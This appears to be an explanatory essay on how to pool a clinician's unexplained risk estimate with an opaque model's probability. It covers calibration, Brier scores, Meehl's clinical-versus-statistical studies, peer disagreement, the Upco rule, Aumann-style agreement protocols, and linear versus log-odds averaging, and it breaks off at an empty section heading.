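# Combining human judgment and model probabilities when neither comes with reasons

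## Two numbers and no reasons: the problem and how success is measured

People who must act on an uncertain outcome often have two estimates of it, one from their own judgment and one from a statistical or AI model. Researchers in psychology, statistics and medicine have long asked how to combine the two into a single number, or which one to follow. The question is harder when neither estimate comes with reasons, because nobody can compare the arguments behind them and choose the better one.

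Suppose a patient is about to have major surgery. The anaesthetist puts the risk of death within 30 days at 8%, and a risk model puts it at 2%. The difference matters because critical care beds are scarce, and a patient at 8% has a much stronger claim to one. When asked why, the anaesthetist can say only that the patient looks worse than the chart suggests, and the model shows only a percentage.

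The patient is invented, but the situation is routine. In *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality* (2020), Wong, Harris and colleagues had surgical teams in 274 hospitals in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand estimate this same risk before each operation by choosing one of six bands, from under 1% to over 50%. For 17,845 of the 22,631 patients, the teams used only their own judgment or a simple grade of physical fitness, and no risk tool.

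Human judgments can come without reasons because they are tacit. A clinician who has seen thousands of patients may register a grey complexion or a slow walk to the bed without putting either into words. Wong and colleagues think clinicians probably take account of frailty, the patient's motivation and the expected technical difficulty of the operation, which the risk tools don't measure. But the 8% might also be based only on a death in the same theatre last week, and a reader couldn't tell which from the estimate alone.

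A model's probability may come without an explanation for several reasons. The output of a large neural network depends on a great many numerical weights, few of which correspond to anything a doctor would recognise as a reason. Other models are simple enough to explain, but the owner keeps the formula private or the hospital's software displays only the result. The American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator, for example, has 21 inputs and a proprietary formula. In all these cases, the doctor at the bedside sees a probability without an explanation.

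### Measuring a probability forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance of an outcome, such as a 2% risk of death, instead of a yes or no. A single forecast is almost impossible to refute, because a patient who dies after being given a 2% risk may have been one of the two in a hundred expected to die. Judging how good a forecaster's probabilities are requires many cases with known outcomes, and even then the usual measures can give conflicting results.

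Before we know anything about a case, the natural starting point is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the relevant population. In the surgical study, 317 of the 22,631 patients died, so the base rate was 1.4%. Both estimates for the invented patient are higher.

A forecaster is calibrated if, among cases given probability p, a fraction p turn out positive. If a calibrated forecaster gives 500 patients a 2% chance of dying, about 10 of them die. Discrimination is how well a forecaster ranks positive cases above negative ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn patient who died had a higher forecast than a randomly drawn patient who lived, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose one patient died and had a forecast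 of 5%, while two lived and had forecasts of 1% and 8%. The patient who died ranks above one of the two survivors, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The Brier score takes in both qualities at once. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If the patient survives, the anaesthetist's 8% costs 0.08² = 0.0064 and the model's 2% costs 0.0004. If the patient dies, the costs are 0.8464 and 0.9604. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, shows that for any group of cases that look alike on the available data, the number with the best average Brier score is the group's own outcome rate. The algebra is short. If a fraction q of the group turn out positive and the forecaster gives all of them p, the average score is

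q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² penalizes poor calibration and is zero when p equals q. The remaining term, q(1 − q), shrinks only if the forecaster can split the group into parts with different outcome rates, which requires discrimination.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Suppose 14 of 1,000 surgical patients die. One forecaster gives every patient the base rate of 1.4%. A second gives 100 patients a 10% risk, and 10 of them die. The second gives the other 900 a 0.44% risk, and 4 of them die. A third forecaster, a pessimist, sorts the patients into the same two groups but doubles the risks to 20% and 0.88%.

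| Forecaster | Numbers given | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for all | 1.4% | Yes | 0.50 | 0.0138 |
| Sorts the patients | 10% or 0.44% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.0130 |
| Sorts, then doubles | 20% or 0.89% | No | 0.81 | 0.0140 |

The base-rate forecaster has a better Brier score than the pessimist, even though it can't help decide who should have the critical care bed and the pessimist knows a good deal about which patients are in danger. Anyone who noticed the doubling could halve the pessimist's numbers and have an excellent forecaster. The base-rate forecaster can't be fixed this way because its numbers contain no information about which patients are in danger. The example also shows that Brier scores for a rare outcome can fall within a narrow range. All three scores look very good next to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% earns on a fair coin. Wong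 and colleagues similarly warn that when deaths are close to nil, a model that rates every patient as low-risk will almost always appear to be right. In their data, the clinicians' judgments had an AUROC of 0.89 and the best risk tool 0.90, though both overstated the risk.

Evidence is easier to add up in log odds than in percentages. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is −2.44 for the anaesthetist's 8%, −3.89 for the model's 2% and −4.25 for the base rate. Suppose a test result is twice as common among patients who die as among those who live. The result doubles the odds of death, which adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the log odds wherever the forecaster started. In percentages, the same result moves a patient from 2% to 3.9%, or from 50% to 67%. Independent evidence adds up in log odds, so a second, independent result of the same strength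 adds another 0.69. Much of the difficulty in combining two forecasts is working out whether the evidence behind them is independent.

### Better than the human, or better than both

We also need to decide what the combined number has to beat. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish two standards. Augmentation means that the human with the model does better than the human alone. Complementarity, which they call synergy, means that the combination does better than either the human or the model alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the stricter standard as a condition on losses, requiring the team's loss to be lower than both the human's and the model's. If the anaesthetist alone has a Brier score of 0.0135 and the model alone 0.0130, a joint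 score of 0.0132 is augmentation without complementarity, while a joint score of 0.0128 would meet both standards.

Augmentation, in which the team outperforms the human alone, is easy to achieve when the model is the better forecaster. The person need only copy the model every time, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, and it is then unclear why the person should take part, ethical and legal considerations aside. Those considerations are sometimes decisive. For example, a hospital that will not let software allocate its beds has good reason to compare the assisted anaesthetist with the unassisted one. But if the aim is simply the most accurate number, a combination fails when it is less accurate than the human or the model alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that in the average experiment with generative AI, the team did better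 than the human alone but worse than the better of the two.

Complementarity also has limits as a measure of success. Ferrario and colleagues note that it depends on known outcomes, so it describes past cases and cannot be used to decide what the anaesthetist should do about the patient now waiting. It is also purely relative, so two bad forecasters can complement each other and remain bad. The label alone does not show whether the gain was trivial or large, or how many hours of staff time it took.

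### Revision, pooling and deferral

"Combining" human judgment and model probabilities can refer to three procedures, and much confusion in the debate comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

In revision, the anaesthetist sees the model's 2% and changes their own estimate from 8% to perhaps 5%. The size of the change depends on the anaesthetist, and the original estimate is lost unless someone wrote it down.

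In pooling, the anaesthetist and the model record their numbers separately, and a formula called the pooling rule combines them into one. The rule may be a plain average or a formula fitted to past cases. Wong and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds weighted inputs on the log-odds scale, and their pooled estimate discriminated better than either source alone. To keep the human input separate, they excluded patients whose teams had consulted a risk tool, but they concede that in an unblinded study other information may have influenced the clinicians without their noticing.

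In deferral, a rule assigns each case to either the model or the human. It might send planned operations to the model and emergencies to the anaesthetist. The answer for the invented patient is therefore either 8% or 2%. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, distinguish this delegation from what they call judgment integration, where the final decision draws on both assessments.

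The distinction is easy to miss when the forecasts are yes-or-no answers. If the anaesthetist answers yes and the model's output is no, the final answer must match one of them, so blending and choosing look alike. With probabilities, the final answer can fall between the two forecasts. So if anaesthetists revise badly, by clinging to the 8% or dropping it at once, that isn't evidence against pooling, because a formula given the same two numbers might do well. A successful formula also doesn't show that people who only see the model's number will weigh it sensibly.

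### Meehl, the formula and the broken leg

Researchers were comparing people's predictions with those of formulas long before computers. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Burgess made an unweighted tally of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and compared it with the opinions of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success on parole and markedly worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the tally gave a prediction for every case. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades using an interview and a thick file on each student.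 An equation with two inputs, an aptitude score and the high school record, was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By "clinical" he meant that a person combines the data informally, in their head, and by "statistical" that an equation or table combines them. The formula did at least as well as the clinician in every study, counting one that Meehl scored for the clinicians but later critics reclassified. Grove and colleagues' meta-analysis, published in full in 2000, covered 136 studies. In Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of it, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the clinician, where "favoured" meant a difference about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The figures published in 2000 differ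 only slightly. In most of the studies the clinician had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more information than the clinician.

Recht argues that the result is true almost by definition. If forecasts are scored by their average performance, the best forecast for each group of similar cases is that group's outcome rate, and statistical methods are designed to find outcome rates. This explains a lot, but it relies on the person and the formula using the same data and on the future resembling the past. A person who has noticed something outside the data may still improve the forecast.

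The 136 studies do not settle that point either, because they compared how well each side predicts, and the less accurate side may still hold information that the other lacks. Clinicians objected early on that they used both methods anyway. Grove and Meehl replied that if an equation predicts success for a dental school applicant and the admissions committee predicts failure, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. That is right about decisions, and about a committee that follows whichever forecast it likes, but it does not rule out a pooled probability. Grove and Meehl themselves allow that a skilled clinician's rating can go into a formula as one more input. An early example is a scale that Phyllis Wittman published in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Several of its 30 items were highly interpretive judgments by psychiatrists.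 Among patients who went into remission, the scale was right 90% of the time, against 52% for the psychiatric staff's own prognosis. So psychiatrists' impressions could be useful in a formula even when the profession's informal way of combining them worked poorly.

Meehl's best-known example gives the strongest case for human judgment. A table puts the chance that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on a Friday at 90%, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the forecast to nearly zero, while the table doesn't include injuries and stays at 90%. Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice such things, but he worried about how often they believe they have. When a clinician insists that a case is different, he proposed checking how often the clinician has been right when making that claim, and ignoring the claim if that record is still worse than the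 table's.

But a broken leg comes with a reason that anyone can check, and the anaesthetist's 8% doesn't. Campagner and colleagues define broken-leg cases more loosely than Meehl did, as cases in which the human is right and the algorithm wrong, so a lucky guess would also count. For a single patient, we can't tell whether the anaesthetist's hunch reflects real frailty or just a bad week. We can distinguish them only with a joint track record, a file of past cases that holds the human's estimate, the model's estimate and the outcome. Suppose the file contains several hundred patients whom this anaesthetist put near 8% and the model near 2%. If about 2% of them died, the anaesthetist's extra worry was noise. If 8% died, the anaesthetist was seeing something that the model missed, whether or not anyone could say what it was.

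## What a bare number tells the other side

A joint track record lets us use the anaesthetist's 8% without knowing where it came from. Similarly, a parent can use a thermometer without understanding how it works, as long as they know how its readings relate to real temperatures. A thermometer that always reads half a degree high is as useful as a perfect one if the parent knows about the error.

We can treat an unexplained probability as a reading of this kind. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the calculation:

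odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report | patient dies) / P(report | patient lives)

Suppose the anaesthetist has rated 10,000 patients, 300 of them at 8%, and 140 of the 10,000 died. If 24 of the 300 died, the anaesthetist gave the 8% rating to 17.1% of the patients who died and 2.8% of those who lived. The ratio of these percentages is 6.1, which raises a patient's estimated risk from the base rate of 1.4% to 8%. If only 12 of the 300 died, the ratio is 2.9, and a rating of 8% from this anaesthetist means a risk of 4%.

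### The argument that reasons are unnecessary

This way of thinking leads to an argument that nobody needs reasons once they know enough about the two sources. It has four premises:

1. A report is evidence for an outcome to the extent that the source gives it more often when the outcome occurs than when it doesn't.
2. A record of past reports and outcomes shows how much more often, however the source arrives at its reports.
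3. A record that covers both sources also shows their overlap, and so how much one report adds to the other.
4. Reasons help only by showing how reliable the sources are and how much they overlap.

If all four are true, someone with a good enough joint track record can form the best possible number from the two reports alone.

The definition of evidence follows from Bayes' theorem, and few people in this debate reject it. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this way of updating correct for anyone who already has the probabilities it requires. But hardly anyone has them, least of all for an adviser they have just met. With two yes-or-no questions and two advisers who report in steps of ten percentage points, a person needs probabilities for more than 300,000 combinations of facts and reports.

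Learning reliability from a record works if the new case resembles the old ones. An anaesthetist who is well calibrated on hip replacements may not be on heart surgery, and a model's record may not apply after a software update. The record also gives only an average, so all the 300 patients rated 8% get the same risk, even if the anaesthetist had excellent grounds for some of those ratings and none for others.

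Learning how much two sources overlap takes far more data than learning what one source's reports mean. A source that reports in steps of ten percentage points has 11 possible reports, so there are 11 death rates to learn. With two such sources there are 121 possible pairs of reports, each with its own death rate. Most of the pairs that matter are rare, because two competent forecasters usually give similar numbers.

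The claim about reasons is the weakest of the four, because a reason can also pass on part of the evidence itself. If the anaesthetist gives the patient's slow walking as a reason, a nurse who knows that the patient has a sprained ankle can correct the estimate. A record of the anaesthetist's past reports would not have allowed that correction. The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that reliability and overlap determine the best number anyone can get from the two reports, which may be quite different from the best number based on the evidence behind them.

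### Splitting the difference and standing firm

Philosophers study a simplified version of this problem, called peer disagreement. Two people are peers in the strict sense if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. When they learn that they have reached different conclusions, each has to decide how much to revise their own.

Adam Elga and David Christensen argue that people should revise their judgment when a peer disagrees. On Elga's equal weight view, a person should give a peer's judgment the same weight as their own. In Christensen's best-known example, five friends split a restaurant bill. One works out in their head that each owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Neither has reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident. Many writers take equal weight to mean averaging the two estimates, which would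 turn the anaesthetist's 8% and the model's 2% into 5%.

Thomas Kelly defends people who hold their ground. If two people study the same evidence and one of them misreads it, the evidence still supports the other's conclusion. The person who read it correctly should give some weight to a competent colleague's disagreement, but also to the original evidence. Averaging their two views would give the correct reading and the mistaken one equal weight.

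Kelly's objection is strong when people can go back and check the evidence. It helps less with a gut estimate. Easwaran and colleagues discuss the workers who, according to philosophical legend, can sort male from female chicks at a glance but can't explain how. One puts the chance that a chick is male at 70% and another at 90%. Both have looked at the same chick, but they may have responded to different cues, and it is doubtful that anyone can separate their evidence from their reaction to it. The anaesthetist is in the same position. They can't set the 8% aside and re-examine the evidence for it, because they have much of that evidence only in the form of the 8%. If they counted the estimate and then added a feeling that the patient looks ill, they might count the same impression twice.

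The debate also fits the anaesthetist and the model badly because they have different evidence. The model may have blood results that the anaesthetist hasn't read, but it has no information about the patient's complexion. When two sources have different evidence, the right answer may be higher or lower than both their numbers.

### When 70% and 70% make 84%

In an example from Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is correct and asks an equally qualified colleague, who works it out independently and is 96% confident. The doctor should become more confident, because the colleague has confirmed the dose. Averaging the two numbers would instead lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%.

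Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule that gives this result. They call it Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", where a credence is a degree of belief. For two people with probabilities p and q, the new probability is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

The rule multiplies the two odds, which is equivalent to adding the two log odds. If two people each put the chance of an event at 70%, each has odds of 7 to 3, and the product is 49 to 9, or a probability of 84%. The two doctors' combined probability is 99.9%. Probabilities of 40% and 90% combine to 86%, and two probabilities equally far from 50% on opposite sides combine to 50%.

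Upco follows from Bayes' theorem if a source's reports have a particular pattern. Suppose an adviser reports to the nearest ten points. When the event is going to happen, the adviser reports 10% with probability 1/55, 20% with probability 2/55, and so on up to 100% with probability 10/55. When it isn't, the probabilities fall from 10/55 for a report of 0% to 1/55 for a report of 90%. A report of 70% then has a probability of 7/55 if the event will happen and 3/55 if it won't, so hearing it multiplies the listener's odds by 7/3. Many other patterns give the same ratio. An adviser who nearly always stays close to 50% could still fit the rule, provided that a report of 70%, for example, is still 7/3 times as likely when the event will happen as when it won't.

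But Upco's answer depends on strong assumptions. One is that a report of 50% is neutral, meaning that it leaves the listener's opinion unchanged. That is badly wrong for surgical deaths, where the base rate is 1.4%. The plain formula combines 8% and 2% into a risk of 0.18%, even though both estimates are above the base rate. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by moving the neutral point to the base rate. Their example is a group of friends in Southern California who know that 80% of days are sunny. If they all put the chance of sun on Saturday at 80%, nobody has learned anything, and the forecast should stay at 80%. The correction is to divide the product of the two odds by the odds of the base rate. The patient's risk is then 11%, because each source adds independent evidence that the risk is above average.

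The evidence behind the two numbers must also be independent once the outcome is given, and for the anaesthetist and the model it is not. Both know the patient's age and the type of operation. In the extreme case one side knows everything that the other does and more. A listener should then adopt the better-informed side's number and ignore the other, as a person who stayed at home would adopt the view of a friend who went out and gathered more evidence. If both sources are calibrated, the same pair of numbers can therefore support very different conclusions:

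| Assumption about the 8% and the 2% | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence, neutral point at 50% | 0.2% |
| Independent evidence, neutral point at the base rate of 1.4% | 11% |
| The anaesthetist has all the model's evidence and more | 8% |
| The model has all the anaesthetist's evidence and more | 2% |

Only the 50% neutral point is plainly mistaken. The numbers themselves don't tell us which of the other assumptions is closest to the truth.

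Upco can fail in a less obvious way when the sources are estimating a rate. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people draw a coin from an urn in which some coins are fair and the rest land heads two times in three. Both put the chance of heads at 60%. Upco gives 69%, but no coin in the urn has more than a 67% chance of heads. Applying Upco to the type of coin instead fixes this. Each person's 60% for heads implies a 60% chance that the coin is biased. Upco raises that to 69%, which puts the chance of heads at about 62%.

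This version of the rule has a strong justification. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) builds on a 2010 result by Franz Dietrich: for opinions about an objective chance, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Suppose two surgeons start out treating every death rate r for a new operation as equally likely. One then sees 1 death in 10 patients, and the other sees 3 in another 10. Their opinions about r are now proportional to r(1 − r)⁹ and r³(1 − r)⁷. Multiplying these gives r⁴(1 − r)¹⁶, which matches the opinion of someone who saw all 20 patients, 4 of whom died.

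But the surgeons had to share their full opinions about r. One would put the next patient's risk at 17% and the other at 33%, while someone who had seen all 20 patients would put it at 23%. Applying Upco to the two percentages gives 9%, lower than either, even though the surgeons saw different patients and the neutral point is 50%. Upco fails here because it treats the percentages as separate clues about the next patient, when both are estimates of the same rate. A percentage also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A surgeon who had seen 1,000 operations could give the same 17% and would deserve much more weight.

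Whether agreement should make the combined forecast more extreme than either number depends on the information behind each one. If the anaesthetist and the model are each using a different sign of what is already going wrong in this patient, their two warnings together justify a higher forecast than either alone. If both are estimating the death rate for patients of roughly this type, the best forecast is probably between their numbers.

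### Can an opaque model be a peer?

The philosophical debate reached medicine when writers asked what a doctor should do if a diagnostic system disagrees with them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) reviews the arguments that followed. For Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020, quoted in *The Deception of Certainty*), peers are equally competent in some domain and disagree about a particular claim. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same patch of skin differently, with similar confidence. Without knowing how the algorithm reached its answer, the dermatologist can't easily tell how much weight to give it. Grote and Berens suggest that deferring may look reasonable, since developers probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several experts. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob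 Busch go further and argue that, as far as knowledge alone is concerned, a doctor ought to follow a more accurate system.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that such a diagnostic system can be a doctor's peer. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons, and one may persuade the other. But a doctor's reasons can't change the system's output. The doctor could only alter its settings until it agreed, which would defeat the purpose of a check. Since the doctor can't responsibly ignore the system's diagnosis either, the whole burden of justification falls on the doctor. Techniques that show which inputs influenced the output don't solve this in their view, because the doctor still has to interpret them. Kempt and Nagel therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", under which the doctor must consult a second human if the system contradicts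 the doctor's diagnosis, but not if it confirms it.

Much of Kempt and Nagel's case concerns responsibility. They imagine a doctor who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel would not allow the doctor to adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. That may be a good rule for deciding who is accountable, but using it to estimate what is wrong with the patient would waste information, since the colleague's death does not change their record.

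They also object that a track record is a global argument and does not apply to a specific disagreement. A model that is right 95% of the time might still be wrong in most of the cases where a good doctor contradicts it. This is a fair objection to quoting the model's overall accuracy. A joint track record partly answers it, because it can show what happened to the patients whom this anaesthetist put near 8% and the model put near 2%. It still can't distinguish between two patients with the same pair of numbers.

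Their rule also gives agreement too much weight. Agreement is strong evidence only when the second source has assessed the case for itself. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) makes the same point about teams of AI agents, and advises clinicians not to count an agent that restates an earlier interpretation as a second opinion. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, worry that a doctor who sees the system's diagnosis first could also work backwards and fit their own to it. Easwaran and colleagues give an example of the effect on the combined probability. Suppose one person is at 80% and two advisers are at 60% each. If the advisers' evidence is independent, Upco gives 90%. But if the advisers have first compared notes and each moved to 69%, and the first person then combines both numbers with their own,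 the result is 95%, because they have counted each adviser's evidence twice.

Pozzi and colleagues think the debate is too concerned with who should win. In their example, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An imaginary treatment system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to wait and monitor because the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding. A second human opinion could take too long and might produce a third recommendation. The doctor could instead treat the system's output as further evidence and settle on a short course of the drug. They add that both sides may be wrong, or both partly right. The choice of treatment depends on the patient's wishes as well as the facts, so the example doesn't show that the two probabilities of bleeding should be blended. But the central advice to treat the output as evidence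 fits the comparison with an instrument. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* takes the same approach with actual probabilities. It suggests adding the clinician's and the algorithm's distributions and rescaling the sum, which is a plain average, but leaves the best method open.

Ferrario and colleagues offer the clearest defence of accepting numbers without explanations. They apply reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually gives the right answer, to the person and the model together. A patient or hospital manager may accept a joint forecast if this kind of clinician, using this model under a fixed procedure, has been reliable at this task. Past complementarity, meaning that the pair has done better than either alone, is strong evidence of reliability. It is not required, because a clinician who always copied a perfect model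 would be reliable without improving on it. A good record is not enough, however. The hospital should also check that the model predicts the right thing, that its accuracy holds up under the conditions in which staff use it, and that someone retests it after each update. This supports the idea that a record can stand in for reasons, but only while the people, the software and the procedure stay much the same.

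### Agreeing by exchanging numbers

So far each side has given its number once, but a theorem the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 suggests they could learn more by continuing to exchange numbers. It concerns two people who start with the same probabilities for everything, observe different things, and update by Bayes' theorem. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, then they must be equal.

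The proof starts with the set of all situations consistent with what Alice and Bob commonly know. In every one of them, Alice's probability for the event is p, whatever she has observed, so the event's overall probability within the set is p. Bob's probability is q in every one of them, so the overall probability is also q. The event has only one probability within the set, so p equals q.

In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described how people could reach this point by announcing their probabilities in turn. Suppose someone draws one of nine tickets, numbered 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob want to know whether it is a 3 or a 4. Alice learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. The ticket is number 1. Alice gives a probability of 1/3, which rules out 7–9. Bob gives 1/2, from which Alice can infer that the number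 is in 1–4. Alice gives 1/3 again. If her range had been 4–6, she would now know that the ticket was a 4 and would have given a probability of 1. Bob can therefore rule out 4, and he moves to 1/3 as well. They now agree on the probability they would have reached by telling each other everything they knew.

Bob learned something even when Alice repeated herself, but only because he knew exactly what she would have announced in every other situation. An anaesthetist doesn't know this about a neural network, and the network has no such information about the anaesthetist. They also don't start from the same probabilities.

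Even two perfect reasoners can agree on a probability without learning anything from each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin, see only their own, and ask whether the coins match. If Alice's coin is heads, she puts the chance of a match at 50%, because Bob's is equally likely to be heads or tails. She would say the same if hers were tails, and Bob also says 50% whatever he sees. They agree at once, but neither can infer anything about the other's coin from the number. If each had said how their coin landed, they would have known for certain whether the coins matched.

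More data can't help them. Both are perfectly calibrated, and a joint track record of a million tosses would show only that the coins match half the time when both say 50%. Any formula that uses only the two numbers must give the same output every time. This is the clearest counterexample to the premise that reasons only help people judge reliability and overlap. Something similar could happen in medicine if one side's fact reverses what the other's implies. Suppose a drug protects patients with one gene variant and harms the rest. If only the doctor knows whether the patient takes the drug, and only the model has the genetic result, each fact alone may barely change the probability, although the two together would be decisive.

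### Protocols that require less than perfect reasoning

Computer scientists have recently replaced Aumann's perfect reasoners with parties who only need to be calibrated in a particular way. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who notices things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch, and a model trained on far more patients than the doctor will ever see. For each patient, the model gives a probability, the doctor responds with one, and they take turns revising until their numbers are within a margin ε of each other. Both then see the outcome before moving on to the next patient.

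Each side must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. When the doctor's last number was 8% and the model replied with 3%, for example, 3% of those cases must turn out positive. The same must hold for every such pair of numbers in every round, and for the doctor's replies to the model. This is much weaker than perfect Bayesian reasoning, because each side's forecasts need to be right on average given only the other's most recent number, not the entire conversation.

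If both sides meet the condition over a long enough series of cases, they come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This follows from the same algebra that splits up the Brier score. Suppose the doctor gave p in some set of cases and the model replied with q. Because the model is calibrated on those cases, a fraction q of them are positive. The doctor's number therefore scored worse than the model's by (p − q)², which is more than ε² if the two still differ by more than ε. While more than a fraction δ of conversations are still going, each round lowers the average score across all cases by at least ε²δ. The average score starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. The agreed forecasts are also more accurate than either side's first forecast, and the gain is larger the longer the conversation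 lasted.

With ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound is 1,000 rounds in the worst case, though real conversations could be much shorter. But a margin of ten percentage points is too wide for surgical deaths, since the anaesthetist's 8% and the model's 2% already agree by that standard. Narrowing the margin to one point, with δ unchanged, raises the bound to 100,000 rounds. A forecaster of rare events starts with a very low Brier score, however, which lowers the bound. From a starting score of 0.0135, the same argument gives about 1,350 rounds. Collina and colleagues also give a version in which the parties exchange only the action they recommend, such as a critical care bed or an ordinary ward. Agreement then means that, by each party's estimate, the other's choice is nearly as good as their own. The bound for this version is 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds when both are 0.1.

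The 2024 result guarantees that the parties agree and improve, but not that they use everything they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows when the final forecasts are at least as accurate as the best rule of some type, such as a linear formula, that could use both sides' information at once. This holds if the conversation runs for enough rounds and two conditions are met. The first is stricter than what the 2024 result asks of each side. In the cases where the other side's last number was p and its own reply was q, no rule of its own type, using only its own information, may have a lower squared error than the reply did. The second condition is on the problem itself. Whenever some rule that uses all the information beats a constant forecast, some rule that uses only one side's information must beat it too, if only slightly.

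Linear formulas satisfy the condition on the problem, because a weighted sum of both sides' facts can predict an outcome only if at least one side's part of the sum does. Collina and colleagues prove that when perfect Bayesians start from the same correct probabilities, the probability they agree on always does at least as well as the best linear formula over both sides' information. This holds in the two-coin example too. Neither coin alone has any relation to a match, so the best linear formula always gives 50%, which Alice and Bob agree on immediately. The guarantee is useful when each side's facts raise or lower the risk more or less separately, but it doesn't help when the outcome depends mainly on how those facts interact.

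A busy clinician could not hold hundreds of rounds of conversation about each patient, and would struggle to meet the calibration condition even in a short conversation. Suppose an anaesthetist sees 500 patients a year and, for 15 of them, responds to the model's 2% risk of death with 8%. If 8% is right, about one of those 15 will die. The anaesthetist would need around seven years to see 100 such patients, about eight of whom would die, and that is just about enough to distinguish a true risk of 8% from one of 2%. By then the hospital would probably have replaced the model. The protocol also requires the outcome of each case to be known before the next one begins, but the outcome here is death within 30 days, so the anaesthetist would have to wait a month to know that a patient had survived.

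Conversation calibration is much easier to arrange for the model than for the anaesthetist. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any existing model into one that approximately satisfies it with any partner, however erratic. The anaesthetist would only have to give a number, and the hospital would have to record what happened. By the algebra above, the model's reply would then be, on average, at least about as accurate as the anaesthetist's number, even if the anaesthetist were badly calibrated. But if only the model meets the condition, its reply is not guaranteed to be more accurate than its forecast before it received the anaesthetist's number.

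## Formulas for turning two probabilities into one

Few clinicians can exchange hundreds of numbers with a model, so a hospital usually has one probability from the clinician and one from the model, and needs a pooling rule to combine them. Common rules can give very different results for the same pair, and the choice of rule can determine what happens to the patient.

Suppose a scan shows a small nodule in a patient's lung. At this hospital, 10% of such nodules are cancerous. The clinician's estimate of the chance of cancer is 30% and the model's is 40%, and neither comes with reasons. The surgeons operate if the chance is above 50%, and otherwise they repeat the scan in three months. That threshold makes sense if an unnecessary operation does about as much harm as a delayed one.

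### Averaging probabilities or log odds

The simplest rule is the weighted average, which statisticians call the linear opinion pool. If the clinician's weight is w, the combined probability is

w × 30% + (1 − w) × 40%.

Equal weights give 35%. A hospital that trusted the model more might set w to 1/4 and get 37.5%. But no choice of weights can give a result below 30% or above 40%, so under this rule the surgeons won't operate.

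The second rule averages log odds instead. The log odds are −0.85 for the clinician's 30% and −0.41 for the model's 40%. Their mean is −0.63, which converts back to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.63), or about 35%.

The two averages nearly coincide here because 30% and 40% are close together and neither is extreme. If the numbers were 1% and 69%, the plain average would still be 35%, but the log-odds average would be 13%, because 1% means odds of 99 to 1 against cancer, while 69% means odds of only about 2 to 1 in favour. The 1% forecast therefore has more influence on the result, which helps if whoever gives very low numbers has good grounds for them. If they are careless, one rash forecast can outweigh a sensible one. A forecast of exactly 0% has log odds of minus infinity and forces the combined probability to 0%, whatever the other forecast is.

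Either kind of averaging is reasonable when the two probabilities come from much the same evidence. The clinician's estimate of the risk may be a little too low and the model's a little too high, so averaging them cancels some of the error.

### Adding independent evidence

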